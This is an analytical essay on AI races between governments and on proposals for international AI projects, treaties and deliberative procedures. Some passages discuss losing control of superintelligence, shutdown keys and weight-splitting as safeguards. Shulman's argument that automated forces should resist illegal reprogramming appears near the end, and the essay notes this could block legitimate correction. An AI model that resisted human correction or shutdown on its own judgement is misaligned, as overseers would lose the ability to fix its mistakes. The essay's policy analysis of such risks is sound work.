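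Some reflection can't happen in advance, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race shortens the time AI systems spend at each level of capability, so researchers make less progress on safety before the next level arrives. People would also have less time to answer questions that require living with a system for a while, such as whether its advice makes officials think better or just agree with it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy would also make it harder to debate values, and that harm wouldn't show up in a model that includes only time.

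### The argument that a lead buys time

Many people in American politics and the AI industry argue instead that if a narrow lead makes a government reckless, it should widen that lead.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, and that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and get safety right. On values, he hoped to rely on the US Constitution's framers and let "radically different values flourish" rather than have one group settle everything.

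Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also in 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer. He thought this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant. The proposal deals mainly with who sets the terms and much less with how long they should deliberate first.

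Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, made a similar argument in October 2026. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He said coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would put the government in a better position to deal with them.

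The race model supports part of this argument, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. But a lead allows time for deliberation only if the leader is willing to let it shrink. Suppose a government thinks its lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months. It would then see a 25% chance of being overtaken during a three-month pause and a 50% chance during a six-month pause. A cautious government might never pause, however far ahead it really was. If a rival stole the model's weights, most of the lead could disappear almost immediately.

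A large lead in capability can leave people little time to think. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed, but citizens and legislators would still have three months to deliberate.

Officials haven't said how large a lead would allow a pause. In a CNBC interview on 30 September, Clayton rejected the idea of pausing more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was probably many years behind in building its own advanced chips. He also said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may be right, since a lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in AI. But if a lead of many years in a key technology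 isn't enough to allow a pause, it is hard to see what lead would be.

### Why a race might defeat itself

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked Amodei's proposal in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that if the democracies race, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race", in which the winner fares no better than the loser, because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, it doesn't matter how carefully the winning government would reflect, because the AI would be in control.

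Tegmark wants each country to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could develop controllable tools freely, but AGI would have to wait until they could give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. He is willing to wait another couple of decades, which would leave plenty of time to debate values. But he also expects the United States and China to coerce the rest of the world into following them, so two governments would decide for everyone whether to wait.

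One reader of the essay thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei puts the chance of losing control at 5% to 25%, and the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. These aren't Amodei's own figures, but someone who accepted them could reasonably prefer to race.

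Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that even people who accept the case for racing should reject its conclusion. The case requires two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

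1. Rivals that can see what is coming will treat the project as a threat to their existence and may attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeds.
2. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress. That is also when control is hardest, and the system would by assumption be strong enough to defeat any army.
3. If the project works, the few people who control it have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners.

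The danger of attack is a serious problem for the claim that a lead gives a government time to deliberate. Katzke and Futerman think a project could avoid a high risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had progressed, or believed they could still win. But rivals who didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, the project would be too large to hide, and rivals who believed they could win would be too close behind for the leader to stop and think. So a lead long enough for careful deliberation is also the most likely to provoke an attack. This argument isn't decisive, because a rival may be too afraid of retaliation to attack, but a leader who feared an attack would still have another reason to hurry.

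Their third danger bears most directly on values. They argue that the AI would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, just as soldiers should refuse illegal commands. Working out those principles takes political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering. A government racing its rivals would probably do this work quickly, in secret and without public input, so it might lose the liberal democracy it was trying to protect.

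### Can rivals agree to slow down?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two the other way round, apparently by mistake, since it would then be best to hold back whatever the other state did.)

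On these numbers, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects a payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should hold back if p is above about 11%, so even very imperfect inspection would be enough.

However, this result depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 9 and racing together is worth 5, a state has to be more than 83% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If racing alone is worth more than 10, no amount of confidence is enough. A government that trusts its engineers and its own values will value racing alone highly, so the governments least inclined to reflect may also be the hardest to persuade to slow down. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. A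 state concerned only with survival would build its own anyway.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Whether they could keep one depends partly on how soon each could see the other cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that agree to pace their progress, and assumes that their internal systems become visible only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Governments with secret projects would face the same temptation. Rivals therefore can't sustain an agreement without information, even though Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous. They also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

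Katzke and Futerman expect inspection to work fairly well, because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would look different from civilian AI. They accept that inspection could become less effective if developers learned to spread training across many sites. The second reason already looks doubtful, since frontier companies are pursuing superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose models they sell to millions of people. Two governments could also verify a pause by counting chips, but neither would learn from this whom the other's AI obeys or what values the other planned to install when the pause ended.

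### Several powers, several sets of values

Competition between governments may hinder deliberation, but it also stops any one of them from imposing a rushed choice on everybody else. In 1685 Louis XIV withdrew the legal toleration of Protestants in France, but his decision did not apply abroad, and many French Protestants fled to countries that would take them. Pierre Bayle published a defence of toleration from Rotterdam the following year, and John Locke wrote another while in exile in the Dutch Republic. If one ruler had governed all of Europe, they might have had nowhere safe to write.

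Suppose any government has a 40% chance of choosing bad values if it decides in a hurry. With one world power, there is a 40% chance that the whole world ends up with bad values. With four equal powers choosing independently, that chance falls to under 3%. But on average, 40% of the world's resources still end up serving bad values in either case. Having several powers improves that average only if the governments that chose badly can learn from the others, trade with them or lose people to them.

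If all four governments were racing, their choices wouldn't be independent, because the race would affect all of them. Suppose it raised each government's chance of a bad choice to 70%, and the choices were otherwise independent. The chance that all four chose badly would be 24%, and on average 70% of resources would serve bad values. A single unhurried power with a 40% chance of a bad choice would do better on average, but there would be a higher chance, 40% rather than 24%, that all resources would serve bad values.

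*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents eight scenarios and treats the degree of centralisation in AGI development as a key determinant of the geopolitical outcome. The scenarios concern which nations gain or lose power more than what they do with it, but centralisation matters for values too. If development is highly centralised, a handful of people could choose for everyone, and they would have time to deliberate if no rival were near. If it is decentralised, more people make choices, but each has less time and less power to stop the others from acting recklessly.

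Competition also protects people better from foreign governments than from their own. A rival power can prevent a government from ruling the world, but usually can't stop it from installing an AI loyal to its leader at home. The rivalry might even make that easier, because the leader can accuse domestic opponents of helping the enemy.

### Values that nobody chose

If several powers survive, competition between them may gradually shape their values, whatever they decide at the start. Nick Bostrom made this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that unrestrained competition could favour beings that work and multiply efficiently over those that spend time on things people now value, such as humour, play and love. He thought only a singleton, a single top-level decision-making body for the world, might be able to prevent this outcome.

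Small differences in growth compound. Suppose two equal powers expand at 10% and 9% a year, because the second spends a little more on things it enjoys. The first will be about two and a half times as large after a century and 96 times as large after five centuries. By then it will hold 99% of their combined resources, although nobody decided that its values were better. Governments could foresee this and drop whatever slowed their growth, including reflection.

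Growth matters less once powers have claimed everything within reach. If defence is then easier than attack, a slower power can keep its share and live as it likes. Carl Shulman, who developed the race model with two co-authors, replied in a 2012 essay that people with humane values could also compete by expanding as fast as anyone and putting off enjoying the results until the expansion was over. They would lose very little by waiting. By the same reasoning, a patient government could compete first and reflect later. But it would have to keep its intention to reflect while behaving exactly like its rivals for a long time, and its officials could get used to behaving that way.

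Competition doesn't clearly preserve variety. It seems to do so best when powers can defend themselves with few resources and nobody gains much by being slightly faster. The powers might create those conditions by agreement, or by running the most dangerous projects jointly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology, according to Cybernews.

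Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to let the two countries exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to let each alert the other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session.

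Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told the other governments that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks.

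The main result concerned weapons. On 20 November Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he thought the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. By late November neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they had yet to decide which operations counted as major.

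These agreements might reduce the chance of an accidental war, but they do little to slow the race. Exchanging test methods could help deliberation more than anything else Bessent described, if it eventually let each side check what the other's systems would do in a crisis. The military agreement requires a human to be involved but doesn't specify who, so either president could comply by giving every order himself.

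It also depends a good deal on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They planned to meet again in Miami in December. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and neither country knows how his successor will see the race.

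## Would a coalition deliberate better than a single nation?

A government that fears losing a race could invite some of its competitors and suppliers into a joint project. No coalition has built a powerful AI, so the case for one rests on argument and analogies with older international bodies. Most of the argument comes from a set of notes Forethought published in January 2026.

The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that America's allies need real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day. William MacAskill, who wrote the main proposal, has since grown more hesitant about it. He explains in a footnote to Forethought's forum version that he now gives more weight to the possibilities that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve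 alignment.

### A project led by democracies

The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy their way in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Members would need the project's approval to train very large models.

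Forethought prefers a coalition to a single government mainly because a coalition is harder to turn into a dictatorship. Each member fears the others and will demand checks on them. MacAskill and Hadshar illustrate the difficulty of a takeover with a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders have to conspire, the chance that all four want to is 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

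In the model, leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another. If there were instead a 5% chance of an international authoritarian wave that raised each leader's chance to 80%, and each leader's overall chance stayed at 20%, the chance that all four want autocracy would be about 2%. That is 13 times the original figure but still far below the 20% chance for a single leader.

The more important number is n, which would be one if the United States could seize the data centres and the model weights. The coalition would then offer no protection. Forethought therefore proposes physical safeguards. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, if technically possible, and nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut the data centres down. MacAskill accepts that Washington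 might refuse this last condition. A milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only its own.

Allies have some leverage to obtain such terms. The United States needs Dutch machines to make advanced chips, and foreign researchers might refuse to work on a purely American project. But this leverage could disappear once the United States has a domestic chip industry or enough chips to complete the project, so allies would need to negotiate early.

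The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought hopes this would create a lead long enough to pause for a few months at crucial moments. Countries outside the project might see that lead as a threat, so the proposal offers benefits to those that stop training frontier models. They would not get a vote, but they would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's AI, a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These offers are meant to make theft, sabotage and rival projects less attractive, but outsiders would have to trust a project that might soon be strong enough to break its promises.

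### Do more people mean more moral views?

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that expanding representation from a coalition to the whole world would add much less than expanding it from one ruler to a coalition. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. The nine founding countries have roughly 760 million inhabitants, so the arithmetic is right.

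The argument for diversity is that if the people deciding hold many moral views, at least some of them will probably be thoughtful and can bargain with the rest. This depends on the number of independent views, which is much smaller than the number of people, because citizens of one country share schools, news and religions, and copy one another's opinions.

If any two people's views have a correlation of ρ, then by a standard statistical formula n people are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, 760 million people are equivalent to only 20 independent ones.

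Suppose the world has eight broad moral traditions, each worth 20 independent views, and the coalition covers two of them. Replacing a single ruler with the coalition raises the number of views from 1 to 40, and including everyone raises it to 160. The first step is still proportionally larger, multiplying the number of views by 40, while the second multiplies it by four. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate how the first step can matter more than the second without mattering the ten million times more that a simple count of people suggests.

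Ebenezer Dukakis, a forum commenter replying to MacAskill and Hadshar, pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own compatriots. If so, nine countries may already contain most of the world's political outlooks, which supports the case for a limited coalition. But the same movement could then win power in several of them at once. Dukakis thought a good design should guard against such correlated failures.

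The 760 million people would also be represented only through their governments. Nine delegations would vote on the AI's specification, and a moral minority in Japan would have no influence unless the Japanese delegation spoke for it.

MacAskill and Hadshar give other reasons for preferring a coalition to a global project. They think the United States would never give up so much power to the whole world, and that demanding it might lead Washington to go ahead alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The higher figure is a reason to worry about a global project's membership, but 31% is still a concern for the coalition.

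### What 52% of the votes can do

Forethought would fix each country's voting share in advance. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. One vote per country would avoid this, but about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate too, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary.

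Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders a combined 15%. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones two-thirds. If every share carries a vote, the results are as follows.

| Who votes in favour | Share | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
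|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and later members holding 15% | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States can block a major decision, and so can the others if they stay united, but the others can never pass anything without American support. As the third row shows, the United States could pass a major decision over the objections of all eight other founders by winning over enough later members.

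The rule's effect also depends on whether the two-thirds is of all shares or only voting shares. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but would not vote. If they bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. Forethought's main proposal guards against both problems by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine could stop a major decision. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this condition. Negotiators of a real treaty would need to restore it, because without it the allies might have very little power over the model specification.

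### Intelsat's temporary terms

Forethought took much of this design from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. In August 1962 Congress passed a law committing the United States to work with other countries on a global satellite system. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements.

According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then go ahead with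 their support and without Europe's. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The other members accepted American control in return for a promise of new terms later. Talks began in February 1969, the members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The new agreement capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT, the American company that had managed Intelsat, had to hand over control by 1979. Countries also gained a procedure for setting up regional systems, which the interim terms had ruled out.

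The United States kept its promise to renegotiate even though it was the dominant country, and it lost its majority as a result. This is the best evidence that interim terms for an AI project could work. However, everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could afford to wait for a stronger bargaining position. A country that led an intelligence explosion might have a much larger lead by the time it had to renegotiate. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to make such a trade.

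American control in the early years also shaped the system's design. American officials wanted and got satellites in fixed positions above the Earth, which would serve poorer countries better than the system AT&T was planning. By 1973, nobody was going to start again with a different design. An AI project's first specification could shape later choices even more, because its systems might be advising all the governments at the renegotiation.

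### The UN Charter's permanent veto

The founders of the United Nations also gave the strongest countries special powers, but they set no date for replacing this arrangement. The United States, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's seat), Britain, China and France can each veto any non-procedural Security Council decision. Amending the Charter requires the support of two-thirds of UN members, including all five, so none of them can lose its veto without agreeing.

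UN members have amended the Charter only five times, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar in a research note for Forethought. All five amendments came between 1965 and 1973 and made room for new members after decolonisation. The UN planned a conference for 1955 to review the Charter but never held it.

Some veto was probably unavoidable, because the US Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would have demanded the same. But France got its seat almost by accident, and it still has its veto more than 80 years later. Winston Churchill had wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the French had needed persuading to accept.

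Governments have changed how the Security Council works without amending the UN Charter. They no longer treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto. The People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat from the government in Taipei in 1971, and Russia later took the Soviet one. These changes altered who held a veto and when it applied, but none removed the veto itself.

Forethought's draft treaty falls between these precedents. It sets a deadline for definitive terms, much as Intelsat's members were obliged to negotiate them. But amending the treaty would be a major decision, which the United States could block. The draft includes no penalty or fallback if the deadline passes without agreement. If the old shares stayed in force, the United States could keep them by refusing every alternative, and the interim terms could last as long as the Security Council veto has.

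### A convention before the explosion

Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* proposes a much simpler arrangement. A panel of experts would watch technical tests, investment and economic data, and declare when an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would promise in advance to respond by pausing frontier AI development for a month and hosting a convention. Any other country that verifiably paused could send delegates.

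The convention would draft treaties on whatever existing law didn't cover. Forethought's examples include the spread of superintelligence, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

The timing is the main attraction. Governments would be close enough to an intelligence explosion to take it seriously and would have better AI to help them think, but no country would yet be powerful enough to ignore the others' threats. A single announcement would also be easier for politicians and the public to act on than gradual acceleration. The month would do little to weaken the leading country's position if that country was more than a month ahead, and the delegates could extend it or agree to postpone particular decisions, such as claims on space.

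A month is still very short. Forethought lists about ten subjects, which leaves three days for each. The San Francisco conference that finished the UN Charter took two months, and American officials had begun planning for it in 1939. By the end of 1943 they had a draft that included the veto. A one-month convention could therefore do little more than choose among texts written beforehand. Forethought expects that announcing the convention would encourage think tanks to write them.

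It is also unclear who would make a reluctant president keep the promise to pause. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could threaten to stop work. That threat would be strong today but weaker at the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI would be doing much of the research. Forethought also expects the United States to have the final say on the treaties, so delegates might influence the result only as far as it allowed.

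One commenter on the proposal worried about the opposite case, in which governments wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect the harm slower progress is doing. The commenter also thought some countries might promise a lot because they never expected to have to deliver.

### What bargaining does to values

Bargaining takes time that a fast-moving project may not have. Intelsat's founders took two years to agree on interim terms and, starting in 1969, another four to replace them. If AI were improving quickly, an ally's request for another round of talks would look like an avoidable delay. Forethought proposes starting with a small group and letting the United States make most decisions alone. That would speed up the project by requiring fewer governments to consent, but the need for several governments' consent is the coalition's main advantage for deliberation.

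Nine governments could still argue for years about distant galaxies while the project worked under a provisional specification, but that specification might settle the main questions in the meantime.

A coalition may also agree only on values that no member objects to. Forethought's draft defines beneficial AI partly as AI that protects individual rights and helps people live "longer, happier and more flourishing lives". Almost any government could agree to that definition, but it leaves open what an AI should do when rights and happiness conflict. Such vague agreement would favour the strongest member, the United States, which could settle that question alone unless it counted as a major decision.

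A supermajority rule reduces this problem. If each of the nine founders had an independent 90% chance of accepting a clause, all nine would accept it only 39% of the time, but at least six would 99% of the time. The founders could then adopt clauses that a few governments disliked, instead of removing everything controversial. Still, a minimal text has some merit, because a coalition that agreed only that the AI must not serve one country, and left larger moral questions open, would avoid many of the worst mistakes.

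The hardest objection to answer is that about nine in ten people live outside the founding countries. MacAskill concedes that the coalition would underrepresent most of humanity but says it may be the best arrangement the United States would accept. He and Hadshar add that most beings whose interests matter are future people, animals or digital minds, whom a world democracy wouldn't represent either. That is true and is a reason to find some way of representing those beings, but it doesn't make leaving out seven billion people who could speak for themselves matter any less.

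### Leaving development to companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AI development in one or more companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks this would be quicker to set up than an international body because it relies on existing property law. It would also give foreign governments and wealthy elites a reason to protect the project instead of sabotaging it.

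He argues that even a privately owned project could be more inclusive than a national one. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. An American project in which all Americans had equal influence, and nobody else had any, would score about 0.96 worldwide. He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92.

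But shareholders generally get votes in proportion to their money, and some shares carry extra votes. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares have one vote each and a special class, which founders might hold, has 1,000. If special shares made up 1% of the total, their owners would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like voting rights to be widely spread. Even then, a shareholder meeting is poorly suited to discussing what a civilisation should value.

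The plan leaves some room for deliberation, because Bostrom means it for the period before full superintelligence and expects people to design something better afterwards, perhaps with superintelligent advice. In the meantime, the company and the government could each resist the other. Their time to think would depend on the number of companies. If there were several, one that paused might lose to a less careful rival. A single company could pause more easily, but far fewer people would be in control. Bostrom also expects that the faster AI advances, the more will depend on the judgement and values of whoever holds the key positions. Wide share ownership would do little to change that during a crisis.

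### Halting development by treaty

A treaty could also stop the race altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, fewer than some 2025 models needed, and monitor any above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI.

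No other proposal here offers nearly as much time. Scher and colleagues want that time mainly for alignment research, but they argue that governments would also need years to deal with problems such as concentrated power, and that a halt would let them build the institutions to do so. They would pause now because nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, whereas Forethought would wait until AI could help with the deliberation. Waiting is better if good advice from AI matters more than extra years, but an early halt is safer if people can't yet trust the systems giving that advice.

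The time would be useful only if the halt lasted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, a developer would need about 1/59,000 as much computation and could easily hide the work. The treaty would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, and governments would track the researchers able to do the restricted work. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

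An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and others joining as necessary. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can respond quickly. Two governments could therefore decide, at first, when to end the halt. The suggested conditions for ending it include years of success in alignment research and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the next systems. None of the conditions requires agreement on what those systems should value, or public discussion of the question.

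## Which procedures could make a government deliberate?

A treaty or a comfortable lead can give a government time to deliberate, but the government still needs a procedure for doing so. Governments and researchers have tried several procedures for getting people to slow down, hear other views and change their minds. Almost all the trials concerned ordinary policy, so they are only analogies for choosing long-run values. The table shows which of the five tests of careful deliberation each procedure might help a government pass.

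| Procedure | Tests it could help with | Tried so far on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that expire unless renewed | Time, reversibility | Surveillance powers, treaties, national constitutions |
| Randomly chosen citizens who study a question together | Information, breadth | Abortion, immigration, energy, chatbot behaviour |
| Someone who speaks for later generations | Breadth | Laboratory games, town planning, carbon taxes, bills in parliament |
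| AI that helps a group find common ground | Time, breadth | Small-group discussions of British politics |
| Honest AI advice on moral questions | Time, information | Nothing comparable |
| AI representatives that act on citizens' recorded values | Time, breadth | Recording the values, but not acting on them |

### Expiry clauses and two-stage constitutions

An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's supporters must win approval again to keep it. Suppose three veto players must all agree to repeal or renew a law, and each has an independent 50% chance of wanting to keep it. A permanent law has an 87.5% chance of surviving, because it ends only if all three want to drop it. Adding an expiry date lowers that chance to 12.5%, because all three must then want to keep the law.

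An expiry date guarantees a second decision about a rule, but that decision may be no more careful than the first, and it can make the rule permanent. In October 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in December 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. By contrast, the American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress let it expire after ten years.

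Expiry dates timed to follow elections can help a government deliberate. Canadian legislatures may override certain constitutional rights for up to five years at a time. No legislature normally sits for longer than that, so voters get an election before the override needs renewing. An expiry clause for a model specification would be safer if it ended only the dangerous powers, such as permission to use AI in policing, and left the protections in force. If the whole specification expired, the protections would disappear too.

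South Africa used an interim constitution to end apartheid before its politicians had agreed on everything. The white minority government wouldn't give up power without guarantees, while the African National Congress (ANC) insisted that only an elected body could write the permanent text. In 1993 negotiators from 26 political groups agreed to adopt a constitution in two stages. The interim constitution took effect in April 1994, with the first election in which all adults could vote. It contained 34 principles that nobody could amend and that the permanent text had to respect.

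The new parliament then had two years to adopt a permanent constitution by a two-thirds majority. It received about two million submissions from the public, most of them signatures on petitions, and adopted a text in May 1996, just before the deadline. In September the Constitutional Court refused to approve it. The judges found, among other faults, that the text protected basic rights too weakly against amendment and gave the provinces less power than the principles required. Parliament revised the text, the court approved it in December, and it took effect in February 1997.

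This process does well on all five tests. A government could copy its structure by first adopting a short specification of mainly prohibitions, such as that the AI must not be loyal to one person, and letting an elected body settle the rest later. But unelected negotiators wrote the 34 principles that shaped the final text. The second stage may also never happen. West German politicians wrote their Basic Law in 1949 as a provisional text for a divided country, but when Germany reunited in 1990, the east joined under it, and it is still in force.

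Officials are already familiar with expiry dates and reviews. Partly for this reason, *AI & Policy 1/3*, a forum post on preparing governments for transformative AI, recommends flexible institutions and required reviews. Its author is very wary of entirely new policy processes.

Governments also have to decide when to use any delay they can get. Carl Shulman, who co-developed the race model, argued in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a pause is most valuable when AI progress is fastest. He opposed an early voluntary pause because it would give influence to the least cautious developers, but said he might support a binding agreement among all the great powers.

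### Who could enforce a deadline on a government without rivals?

The ANC won 312 of the 490 seats in the body that wrote South Africa's constitution, 15 short of two-thirds, so it needed other parties' votes. It also depended on an army, a civil service and businesses that its opponents had run for decades. It therefore had practical reasons to obey the Constitutional Court. A government might have no such reasons if its AI had replaced its soldiers and officials and it had no foreign rival.

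The AI could enforce the deadline by refusing to act on an expired specification. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argued that automated armies and police that reject illegal orders must also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, since otherwise a leader could reprogram them to obey. But such an AI has to judge which attempts are illegal. If it judges wrongly, it may block the people trying to correct it, and an expiry clause would then have made the mistake harder to reverse.

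Shulman proposes settling the hard cases beforehand, including constitutional crises like those in Latin America in which the army chose a side. He wants rival political factions to examine together how an AI would behave in such cases, and a large supermajority to approve its motives. He also suggests very fast judicial review and perhaps more frequent elections, but he admits that the problem isn't easy and that institutions resist changes of this size.

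A country could also divide control of the AI among its own institutions, as Forethought would among the members of its coalition. For example, five bodies, including the opposition and the highest court, could each hold a key, and the AI couldn't run past its expiry date unless three of them agreed. If each had an independent 10% chance of giving in to an unlawful demand, the chance that at least three would do so would be under 1%. If the leader already commanded a loyal automated police force, and each holder's chance of giving in rose to 60%, the chance that at least three would give in would be 68%. So the keys would have to be in place before the government had the power to take them.

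Both methods exist only as proposals. South Africa and the United States show that governments often respect expiry dates when others can punish them for ignoring one.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen roughly at random, who study a question and make recommendations. Ireland's parliament set one up in 2016, with 99 citizens and a Supreme Court judge as chair. Its first subject was the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, which dated from 1983. Over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, the members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women with personal experience of the law.

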